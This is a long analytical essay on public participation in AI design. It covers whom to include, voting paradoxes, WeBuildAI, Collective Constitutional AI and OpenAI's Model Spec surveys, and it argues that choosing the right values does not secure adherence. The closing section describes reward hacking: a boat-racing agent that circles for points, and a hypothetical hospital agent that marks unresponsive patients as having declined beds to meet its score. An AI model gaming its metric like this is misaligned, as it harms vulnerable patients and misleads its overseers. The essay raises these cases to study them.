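The hospital can't avoid the problem by holding a vote on who should vote, since it would need a list of voters for that vote too. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, argue that a decision can be democratic without being democratic "all the way down". If a departing monarch decrees that everyone may vote, and the people then debate freely and vote unanimously, their decision is democratic even though nobody voted on the decree. Managers could therefore appoint the hospital's first panel themselves, though they would still need to justify their choice of members to people.

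Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. If a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, that is a reason to investigate. The principle works better in this role than as a way of deciding who gets a vote. They also count forms of influence other than voting, such as a right to speak, representation by a union, or a duty on decision-makers to review how a decision affects people.

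### People a panel could miss

Suppose a woman without a residence permit hears that the hospital puts patients' records into a computer system. She stays at home when she falls ill because she fears that the immigration authorities will see the records. She may be more badly affected than anyone on the waiting list, but the hospital has no record of her. Who else stays away depends on which rule the hospital chooses, so this is a practical example of Goodin's problem. A panel recruited from the waiting list would not include such people, so the hospital would have to look for them through charities, family doctors and community groups.

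Lagerspetz limits the principle to "competent adults" to avoid disputes about children, animals and future generations. A hospital can't set children aside so easily, because they have an obvious interest in its care. A sixteen-year-old who has been in and out of hospital for years could probably contribute more to a discussion of waiting times than most adults. A baby would depend on a parent or an advocate, but parents don't always speak for children in general, because each wants a bed for their own child.

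Most of next year's patients are alive now and well enough to attend a meeting, so the hospital can include them by inviting local residents. Future patients who are not yet born can't attend or choose anyone to speak for them. The hospital could appoint someone to represent their interests. Lagerspetz thinks this might improve the decision, but he doesn't count it as participation because the people represented never authorised the representative.

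People far away may be affected if the vendor sells the same software abroad or used their data to build it. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) uses the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with them, such as those whose online posts become training data. Moderators on the discussion site Reddit, for example, made about 8,000 of its forums private in protest at the company's data deals with AI firms. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder when a system is open to the public. It seems reasonable for the hospital not to give people abroad a vote on its waiting list, but they could still have a right to know that their data is in the system and to complain about it.

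### Stakes or a lottery

In these cases, some people have much more at stake than others. A delay could kill one patient, while a healthy resident may never need a bed. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. Fung and Gray describe a similar idea as a way of treating people as equals, even though their votes don't count equally. Parent–teacher associations already work somewhat like this, since they admit a school's parents and teachers but not the rest of the neighbourhood.

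Someone has to measure the stakes, which is difficult. Patients have a reason to exaggerate theirs, and a doctor who assessed them would be making much the same judgement that goes into the ranking rule. If the hospital gives urgent cases more votes because urgency matters most, it has partly decided the ranking rule before the vote.

The hospital could avoid this by drawing a panel at random from the city's residents, so that everyone has the same chance of a seat and managers can't pick their friends. Residents who don't know which illness they will have may also judge more fairly between types of patient than the patients do. But a random panel can easily miss a small group. If 2 per cent of residents have several chronic illnesses, a panel of 50 will contain one of them on average, and more than a third of such panels will contain none.

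Many projects do neither and take whoever volunteers. Bondre, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, warns that this tends to produce panels of educated people who are comfortable with technology, and would give priority to people who are vulnerable to harm from the system. *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) compares lotteries with elections but doesn't say which is better. People may be readier to accept representatives they have elected, while a lottery may choose representatives who resemble them more closely.

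The hospital could combine the methods by drawing most seats by lot and reserving some for people with chronic illnesses and for those who have avoided care. Managers would have to choose how many seats to reserve, and that number could decide a close vote.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Once the hospital has chosen whom to ask, it has to combine their answers. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a group decision, shows that combining them can go wrong even when everyone's preferences are clear.

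Suppose there are three possible admission rules. Rule A favours patients with a short expected stay, rule B puts medical urgency first, and rule C puts the longest wait first. The three groups rank them as follows.

| | Staff | Patients | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A |
| Third choice | C | A | B |

If each group has one vote, A beats B by two votes to one, because staff and residents prefer it. Staff and patients prefer B to C, and patients and residents prefer C to A. Every rule therefore loses to another, and none is the majority's choice. Managers who put the rules to the vote in pairs could get any result they liked by choosing the order. For example, if they began with B against C, B would win and then lose to A, while beginning with A against B would make C the final winner.

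A Borda count avoids the circle by giving points for each place in the ranking. With three options, a first choice earns 2 points, a second choice 1 and a third choice 0. The hospital can give each group a weight and multiply the group's points by it. If staff have a weight of 0.5, patients 0.3 and residents 0.2, rule A scores (0.5 × 2) + (0.3 × 0) + (0.2 × 1) = 1.2. The table shows how the scores change with the weights.

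| Staff | Patients | Residents | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Equal | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.9 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | C |

Everyone's preferences stay the same from row to row, yet each of the three rules wins once, so whoever sets the weights can settle the outcome. Even a small change can be enough. If staff have a weight of 0.46 and patients 0.34, with residents still at 0.2, B narrowly beats A. A hospital could choose the winner itself this way and still truthfully report that it had counted everyone's views.

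### WeBuildAI

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports an early attempt to use this kind of voting to build a real algorithm. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh that collects surplus food from shops and other donors. Its dispatchers choose which food pantry, shelter or other organisation receives each donation, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day one dispatcher might handle more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

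The researchers recruited 23 participants: three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. A couple who took part together counted as one participant. Each participant began by answering 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in features such as travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood, and how recently they had received food.

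The researchers used these answers to train a model of each participant's judgement. The model scores an organisation by adding up its features, each multiplied by a weight. The researchers assumed that people usually choose the option with the higher score, and fitted the weights to each person's answers.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, compared them with the trained models, and chose the version that represented them better. Ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rules. One of the five kept his rules because he thought policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions, even though his rules predicted only 76 per cent of his new answers and the trained model predicted 90 per cent. One member of staff emphasised poverty and income when writing rules, but travel time when comparing pairs. What people appear to value can therefore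 depend on how a researcher asks them.

For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible organisations, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought a group's influence should depend on its role. Averaging their suggestions gave staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Each group split its votes equally among its members, so each of the three staff had about 15 per cent of the total and each participant from a recipient organisation had 3 per cent. A human dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations and makes the final choice.

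Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018. The median journey was 5.5 miles, compared with 6.15 miles under the dispatchers, and the food went to poorer neighbourhoods. The less-favoured half of the organisations received about 20 per cent of donations instead of 5 per cent. The Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same amount and 100 if one gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. Random allocation would have lowered it to 32.

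These improvements are large, but participation may explain little of them. The algorithm was compared with busy people working from memory, and the charity already wanted a more even distribution. A programmer who had consulted nobody might have done just as well with a rule that favoured nearby organisations in poor areas, but the study did not include such a rule. The interviews provide better evidence for participation. Participants said that the process made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in it, though one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food.

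The clients who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that clients rarely know where the food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests. All the participants were white except one, who was Asian. Under the all-affected principle, these are serious gaps, because a missed delivery matters most to someone with nothing else to eat. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in later work and to test the system in the field.

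In 2021, *Stakeholder Participation in AI* listed combining preferences mathematically as one of several established approaches to participation. Delgado and colleagues' later review included other projects in which trained models voted on people's behalf. Some of this work has since moved to language models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* reports that AI companies have funded democracy research focused on deliberation and random selection, and that some developers have asked the public to help write constitutions for their models.

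### Himmelreich's argument against democratising AI

All this takes a great deal of work. Many of the food charity's participants attended four or five sessions over a year to help decide who should receive surplus bread. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, doubts that such efforts are generally worthwhile. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct it, his main argument runs as follows:

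1. Participation costs time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification.
2. An institution can justify it by pointing to coercion, to pervasive effects on people's lives, or to a system of cooperation that people are involved in.
3. AI is coercive only in areas that were coercive already, such as the courts.
4. Any pervasive effects come from the social structures around AI and not from AI itself.
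5. AI neither creates systems of cooperation nor draws people further into them.
6. The case for democratising AI is therefore too weak to justify the costs.

Hardly anyone disputes that participation takes time and money. Himmelreich adds that this is unfair, because the most marginalised people have the least time and money to spare. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and looking for other ways to protect people who can't take part effectively. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representatives of each group to take part rather than everybody, which also reduces the time and money needed.

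As the previous section described, Maas and Moreno Inglés answer Himmelreich's objection about coercion by arguing that people can no longer opt out of AI. Wielinga and Buijsman give a more specific answer, using the example of algorithms that government agencies use to look for benefit fraud. In Dutch municipalities, civil servants have often developed such systems without any policy decision by elected politicians. Even if the software adds no new coercion, it can change how the state uses its existing powers without voters having any say. This also weakens another of Himmelreich's objections, that democratising AI would duplicate existing forms of governance.

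Himmelreich's claim about pervasive effects is hard to maintain for social media. Wielinga and Buijsman point out that social networks and search engines could not have their present influence without their algorithms. Maas and Moreno Inglés go further and deny that anyone can separate AI's effects from society's, because developers build values into a system when they define a term such as "fair". Himmelreich's claim is stronger for the hospital, which was deciding who got a bed before it bought any software, so if patients deserve a say in that decision, they already deserved one then.

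Maas and Moreno Inglés don't contest the claim about cooperation, although they could have. If the hospital trains its system on patients' records, the patients contribute to a shared project and could ask for fair terms in return. This would justify a say over how the records are used more clearly than a say over the ranking.

The argument also assumes that participation is justified only if its benefits outweigh its burdens. Wielinga and Buijsman question this assumption. They think people should be able to speak and have decision-makers take them seriously, whether or not the outcome improves. They cite an experiment in which groups could discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods. Participants then thought the process was fairer, although 80 per cent of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman admit that another explanation is possible, since people may simply have discovered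 that the algorithm had already found the best division.

Himmelreich objects to the assumption that more people should always take part in more decisions, not to democracy in general, and he supports deliberation about how to govern AI. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply to sceptics in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* by identifying eight arguments they consider plausible but mistaken. They too accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks.

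His argument shows that a system doesn't need a citizens' panel simply because it contains AI, but it doesn't show that patients should have no say in the ranking. If rationing beds affects people's lives deeply enough to justify participation, the hospital should involve them in its admissions policy, which now includes the software's ranking rule.

### Voting and deliberation

Voting counts people's preferences as they are, while in deliberation people give reasons, listen to one another and perhaps change their minds. Voting is much faster. Once Lee and colleagues had built their models, the software took about five seconds to produce recommendations for a donation. But voting gives careless opinions the same weight as considered ones. One volunteer in the study worried that other participants had put less thought into their models than she had.

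Deliberation can end the circle of majorities. Residents in the hospital example prefer C, then A, then B. If they hear from doctors that the short-stay rule would delay very sick people, they might move B above A while keeping C first. Patients and residents would then prefer B to A, and staff and patients would still prefer B to C, so B would beat both alternatives. But the residents might also listen to the doctors and change nothing, and the hospital would still need a way to decide.

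People can also learn from each other without reaching agreement. Staff at 412 Food Rescue had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short journeys. When they saw the volunteers' models, they found that some volunteers gave the needs of recipient organisations equal weight. One staff member realised that she had probably been listening to the people who complained.

Discussion favours people who are confident and whose experience others readily believe. Wielinga and Buijsman describe meetings in which people of colour have to prove that each slight they report was not a misunderstanding, which is nearly impossible. A patient who says that nurses don't take her pain seriously might face the same demand on a hospital panel. In a secret ballot, her vote would at least count without her having to prove anything. Even a good discussion doesn't guarantee that participants will have any influence.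 The Knight First Amendment Institute cites President Macron's citizens' assemblies in France as evidence that deliberation by randomly selected people has failed to produce results in practice.

Both methods can produce a majority decision that badly harms a few people. Suppose a new ranking rule would shorten the wait by two days for each of 90 patients and lengthen it by 30 days for each of ten others. If all the patients vote for whatever shortens their own wait, the rule passes by 90 votes to ten, although it adds 300 days of waiting to save 180. Weighting votes by the number of days at stake would defeat the rule.

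If the ten patients would each wait only 15 days longer, the total harm is 150 days, and the rule passes even with weighted votes. But those ten might be patients who could die from the delay. For the weights to reflect that, someone would have to decide before the vote how many days of waiting are as bad as a death.

Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political theorist Iris Marion Young to explain why a democratic decision can still be unjust. If an elected government orders a predictive policing system, citizens have had an indirect say in it. But the system may reinforce harmful stereotypes about a minority, and the government may never have given that minority's views due weight. Young therefore wanted oppressed groups to have guaranteed representation, so that somebody would speak for them even though the majority could still outvote them.

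A hospital could protect such groups more firmly by setting limits that a vote cannot override. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participation to choices that people can justify by principles everyone accepts, though they leave open who would set the limits. The value dams of value-sensitive design similarly let a small number of strong objectors eliminate an option. The hospital might set a maximum wait for each level of medical urgency and let the panel choose any ranking rule that keeps waits within it. This would protect the ten patients from the other 90, but not the woman who is too afraid of the hospital to join its waiting list.

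## Public input into the values of general-purpose models

A company that trains a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can't list the people the model will affect. A hospital that buys software to rank its patients can at least find most of the people who will wait for its beds, but a general-purpose model may draft a hospital's letters, mark school essays and advise someone on a divorce, in countries where the company has no staff. By the time a hospital builds a ranking system on the model, the company has chosen the training data and decided which requests the model should refuse.

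Some AI companies have asked the public how their models should behave. These projects differ in whether the answers changed what the company wants the model to do, and in whether participants could have required the company to make that change.

### The participatory ceiling

In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed the ways people outside a company contribute to a general-purpose model, which they call a foundation model. They graded each of these ways on Delgado and colleagues' four modes of participation, which range from consultation to ownership.

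The most common way to gather human input on a general-purpose model's values is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Crowd-workers or contractors compare two answers from the model, developers train a second model to predict these preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward in further training. Suresh and colleagues class this as consultation in every respect, because workers only rank answers by standards the developers have set. Red-teamers, outside experts who try to make a model misbehave, may discuss their findings with the developers, who then decide what to fix. Members of the public who help to write a model's rules have no say over its training data, its uses or its release.

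Suresh and colleagues conclude that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far affected communities can shape a model meant to be useful almost everywhere. One reason they give is that companies answer to shareholders and deny liability for what others do with their products, so they have little incentive to share control. The other is that participation has traditionally relied on local knowledge, which is hard to apply to a model with no particular setting. A high-school teacher could say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in their classroom, but much less about whether a language model should value "being respectful" above "conveying clear intentions".

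The second reason better explains why public input tends to be vague than why the public has so little power. National laws are general too, and people who know nothing about drafting them can still vote out the legislators. Suresh and colleagues point out that a government or an open-source community would also have to run a model's development centrally, but a public body could give people a binding vote, which no AI company has to do. People's local knowledge is probably of limited use in shaping any general-purpose model, but how much power they have over it depends mainly on who owns it.

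### Participation by sector

Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation closer to where people use a model. They describe three layers, named after parts of a building. The "foundation" is the general-purpose model. Above it is the "subfloor", the shared data, tests and rules for one sector, such as health care, which a nonprofit, union or local government might manage. The "surface" is a single application, such as one clinic's chatbot.

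One of their examples is software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the notes. It has to understand many accents and dialects, but a single clinic rarely has enough recordings to test this. In the subfloor, patient organisations could pool recordings from their communities, use them to improve a shared speech model, and list the most dangerous errors. An organisation in a mostly Black community might collect recordings of African American Language and ask for checks on maternal care. Each clinic would then decide with its own patients whether to use the software.

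A sector could also put pressure on the company that makes the general-purpose model. One journalist who objects to an AI company's use of published articles has little bargaining power, but a media union could negotiate a licence for thousands of writers. For banking, Suresh and colleagues suggest using hotlines and spot checks to catch fraud-detection systems that wrongly decline some groups' payments, and reporting the results to the industry's existing standards council.

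All three examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed each with someone who works in the relevant field. They accept that the layers could make it harder to tell who is responsible for a failure, and that a subfloor with a very large remit could become as remote as the company beneath it. An adapted model also inherits faults from the original, and a patients' association may be unable to find them.

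Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, describes two years of work in Montréal with 30 community organisations on an image generator that planners could use to picture public spaces. The organisations supplied 634 concepts, which the project condensed into six criteria. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, which Mushkani used to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, an existing general-purpose model.

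Residents at a later workshop made 2,100 further judgements. They favoured the adjusted model in 700 and the original in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100, just over half. The input changed the local version's target and had some effect on its images. Mushkani argues that a city should treat this neutrality as information rather than force it into a preference. The organisations had no power over the original model, and its makers did not have to adopt anything they learned.

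### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked the public about a model's general principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) believe that this produced the first language model trained on principles from a public process.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults. The sample reflected the population's age, gender, income and geography, but the survey company's tools did not let them balance it by race. They screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The filter probably improved the answers, but it also removed some indirect stakeholders, such as people who have never heard of chatbots but may still receive a letter written by one.

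Participants used a version of Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of them drawn from Anthropic's existing principles. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could propose one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

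Some of the moderators' choices were substantive. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a chatbot could not report anything. An AI system with access to email can report illegal activity, so the public's view on this would now matter.

The software sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The researchers then scored each statement by its "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees by the same probability for the other group:

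GAC = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

Suppose 90 per cent of group A and 85 per cent of group B agree with a statement. It scores 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. Another statement, with 95 per cent support in group A and 70 per cent in group B, scores 0.665. If group A is twice as large as group B, the two statements have almost the same overall support, at 88 and 87 per cent, but the second scores lower because its support differs more between the groups.

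Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles, which the company calls its constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so the first statement would have passed and the second would have failed. The cut-off was stricter than majority rule, because even a statement that everyone in one group supported needed the support of about 72 per cent of the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nonetheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

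The rule protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough to form one of the groups. It also favours statements that hardly anyone disputes. The final constitution leaves out two of the researchers' opening statements about whether the AI should put the common good or individual liberty first, as well as those about free speech and the needs of marginalised communities. Suresh and colleagues criticise this selection because it left the developers to decide which values counted as fundamental. The method found what the participants had in common, but gave the model no guidance on their most serious disagreements.

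After merging similar statements, the researchers turned each one into an instruction for comparing two answers. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The public constitution has 75 of these principles.

Under Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, an AI model uses the principles to judge which of two answers is better, and these judgements guide further training. Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping the data, settings and random seeds the same. The table compares the two models. Its last two rows give ratings, where higher is better, from people who chatted with both models and chose the answers they preferred.

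| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding, % correct | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics, % correct | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The models were about equally capable. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant, and barely so. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model with a 22-point lead would win about 53 per cent of comparisons.

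The public model did better on a test of social bias, which uses questions that can't be answered from the information given and checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. It showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. Participants had asked for an AI that was accessible to disabled people, which Anthropic's constitution did not specifically mention. The public model was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people dispute. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

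These results show that changing the written principles can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but not that the public has to write them. A developer who had thought of accessibility and impartiality might have produced the same improvement, much as the hospital designer in an earlier section guessed the patients' rule. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of how well the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet tested this for individual principles.

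The public's answers clearly changed what the experimental model was trained to do, but they had much less effect on Anthropic's product. According to the March 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

The instructions told participants they would "play a part in the decision-making processes" of a leading AI laboratory, but the researchers kept control of the process, and Anthropic decided what to do with the result. Nobody asked participants whether Anthropic should build the model, what data it should use or who should be allowed to buy it.

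They also had no say in how to settle conflicts between the principles. One principle favours the answer most likely to go along with a user's questions "without filter", while another rules out advice on breaking the law. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model and write that future projects will need much more human input on them.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, states how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of whom were in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their own language.

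Each participant saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each request and gave reasons. Participants therefore had concrete replies to compare, not just abstract principles, though OpenAI chose all the requests. They did not read the Model Spec, but an AI model then ranked the same replies according to it so that the researchers could compare the model's rankings with the participants'.

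On average, participants agreed with the AI model about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The overall figure may exaggerate support for the Model Spec, because some of the agreement could come from the AI model's earlier training on data about human preferences and not from the document.

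OpenAI looked for changes that would reduce the disagreements. In one approach, an AI model generated new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer together. In the other, a researcher read people's answers and drafted the changes. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated approach missed. OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals but did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant.

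OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the project, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a particular person or group. The new version allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of topic, politician or party.

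OpenAI did not adopt two more permissive proposals:

- Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences. OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale.
- A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to allow this, but postponed it until it had better safeguards.

Both decisions are defensible. Participants judged single conversations, so they had little reason to consider how a million tailored political messages could affect an election, or how a company would keep erotica away from children. A longer process could have presented these risks to them and asked again. Instead, OpenAI weighed the risks itself, and participants had no chance to reply.

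The survey led OpenAI to revise its rules for a widely used product. The change to the political rule was modest and mostly clarified an existing permission. OpenAI also states that it is less likely to adopt public proposals for rules with higher authority in the Model Spec, so the public has the least influence over the rules that users can't override. Participants had no power to require any of the changes.

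### Who writes the rules for leading models

The companies' own staff still write these documents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) said that the first draft reflected the company's existing documentation, research and experience. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied the February 2025 version, described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said that the company wanted to consider much broader public input in future.

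OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the fullest account of the process. Anyone who works at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI credits public feedback with many changes since 2024, but this includes feedback forms and published criticism as well as its surveys, so the effect of the surveys alone is unclear. The most recent update in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), from August, covers relationships between teenagers and chatbots, and questions that rest on false premises. The announcement doesn't mention a public consultation.

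Anthropic's staff likewise wrote the much longer constitution that the company published for Claude in January 2026, with comments from outside experts.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to the principle that "humanity should be in control" of how people use AI and how its behaviour is shaped. In practice, a user who objects to a rule can write to OpenAI, criticise it publicly or switch to another company's model. These actions put pressure on OpenAI, and publishing the rules makes them more effective because critics can tell whether a bad answer is a mistake or company policy. But none of them obliges OpenAI to respond. OpenAI's surveys would count as consultation on Arnstein's ladder.

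Bondre points out that the EU AI Act's provisions on risk management do not explicitly require participation. No body comparable to Oakland's privacy commission reviews new versions of the Model Spec.

### One model, several sets of values

A company could avoid some of these disputes by letting one model serve people with different values, which researchers call pluralistic alignment. They distinguish three versions. If someone asks whether a universal basic income would help the economy, a model could set out the range of reasonable views, argue from whichever viewpoint the user chooses, or give different answers on different occasions, in proportion to how common each opinion is in some population.

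OpenAI's survey data show why a single answer can't please everyone. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used about 15,000 criteria from the same participants for what a good reply to 986 requests should do or avoid. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while others wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context.

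The researchers released two versions of the data. The full version keeps such conflicts. The shorter one keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria for each request, and for the request about polygyny it leaves out both demands about religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

They also tested whether scores based on the criteria predicted which replies people would prefer. In a follow-up with 982 people, some of them new to the study, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two replies a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking in about 75 per cent of comparisons. A company could therefore satisfy the crowd's average preference fairly well and still disappoint many individuals.

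The Model Spec already leaves some choices to users. OpenAI divides it into hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, and defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. A user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to insult them for fun, but no user can get help making a bomb. OpenAI has also suggested that it might one day offer several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different outlook.

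Letting users adjust a model's behaviour reduces the number of questions that need one answer for everybody, but the most contentious ones remain. Someone has to decide where the hard rules begin. OpenAI's refusal to write tailored political messages, for instance, protects the people who would receive them, and they would lose that protection if each user could choose. Someone also has to write the defaults, which matter because many users will never change them. That includes deciding which views count as reasonable if the model is meant to set out every reasonable view, or which public to match if it is meant to reflect public opinion.

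It also matters who chooses the values a model follows. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions from businesses that build products on the company's models above instructions from the people who use those products. If a hospital builds its admissions system on such a model, its managers can tell the model to favour patients with a short expected stay, and the nurse using the system may be able to adjust how it explains the ranking. The patients never type anything into the system, so they cannot choose among the sets of values the model can serve, however many there are.

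## Whether choosing the right values makes a capable system safe

Suppose the hospital in the example gives its patients everything that participants usually lack. It finds the people its admissions affect, gives them a binding vote, and adopts the rule they choose, which favours urgent cases and people with nobody at home to look after them. The hospital then replaces the ranking software with an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent reads referrals and test results, assigns beds, messages patients and arranges discharges, and no nurse approves its decisions. The patients may still have reason to fear the agent, even though they decided whose values it should serve.

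### The argument

A short argument explains why:

1. Stakeholder-centred design, whether value-sensitive or participatory, settles a system's target.
2. Safety from a capable system also requires adherence to that target.
3. A well-chosen target does not secure adherence.

If all three premises are true, such design is still important, but it cannot by itself make a capable system safe. Similarly, a patient needs a doctor who prescribes the right drug and a pharmacist who dispenses what the doctor prescribed, so a hospital with excellent doctors still has to check its pharmacy.

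The argument is about capable systems because their failures can do serious harm before anyone corrects them. When the software only ranked patients, a wrong ranking could do harm only if the nurse missed it. The agent could misallocate every free bed before the day shift arrives.

### Target and adherence

The argument rests on an established distinction in AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between the normative problem of deciding which values or principles, if any, to build into an AI system and the technical problem of building them in so that the system reliably does what it ought to do. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, also observes that AI could be safe and reliable but still far from what people truly want.

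In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He deliberately left out the problem of working out what the right thing to do is, and he also left out competence. Under his definition, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if the assistant believed the person wanted apples.

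Adherence, as used here, covers more than Christiano's "trying". The admissions system put very sick patients in danger when it misread their blood tests after the laboratory changed its units, but Christiano would probably call that an honest mistake. Christiano's definition also considers only the operator's wishes, so an agent that faithfully tried to do what the hospital's managers wanted would be aligned with them, whatever the patients thought. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) likewise points out that the usual definition of alignment doesn't specify whose values are the proper target.

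Several steps separate patients' values from what a system does. Somebody writes the values down as a rule, and developers turn the rule into a score for training. Training produces a system that scores well on the training cases, and the system is then used on new ones. Participation mostly concerns the values and the written rule. The system can still fail to adhere to the rule later, either because the score captures it badly or because the system behaves differently in new conditions.

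Gabriel's example of a bad score comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its points, and it went in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race. Nobody had disagreed about the purpose of a boat race, so consulting more people about it would not have helped.

### Four versions of the hospital agent

The hospital's agent can have an inclusive target (the patients' rule) or a narrow one (the earlier rule that managers and the vendor wrote to free up beds quickly). It can adhere to either target well or poorly.

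| Target | Adherence | Who is harmed | What the hospital would need to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | Good | People who lose out under any fair rationing, and anyone the participants overlooked | The number of beds, or a detail of the rule |
| Inclusive | Poor | Potentially any patient, including those the rule was meant to protect | The training, testing and supervision of the agent |
| Narrow | Good | Patients with several chronic illnesses, every night | The rule |
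| Narrow | Poor | The same patients, plus anyone whom a fault affects | Both |

An agent that follows the patients' rule well is the safest of the four, but it is not harmless. Someone still has to wait. The woman who stays away because she fears the immigration authorities is not in the records, so the agent can't give her a bed however well it follows the rule.

Now suppose the agent has the patients' rule but follows it poorly. Its developers scored it in training on how few urgent patients were still waiting at the end of each day. A patient who declines a bed no longer counts as waiting, so the agent starts to record anyone who doesn't answer a message within ten minutes as having declined. This most harms patients who are too ill to reach the phone and have nobody at home to answer it. The hospital can truthfully say that patients wrote the rule, and the rule includes an allowance for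 these people, but the agent doesn't apply it.

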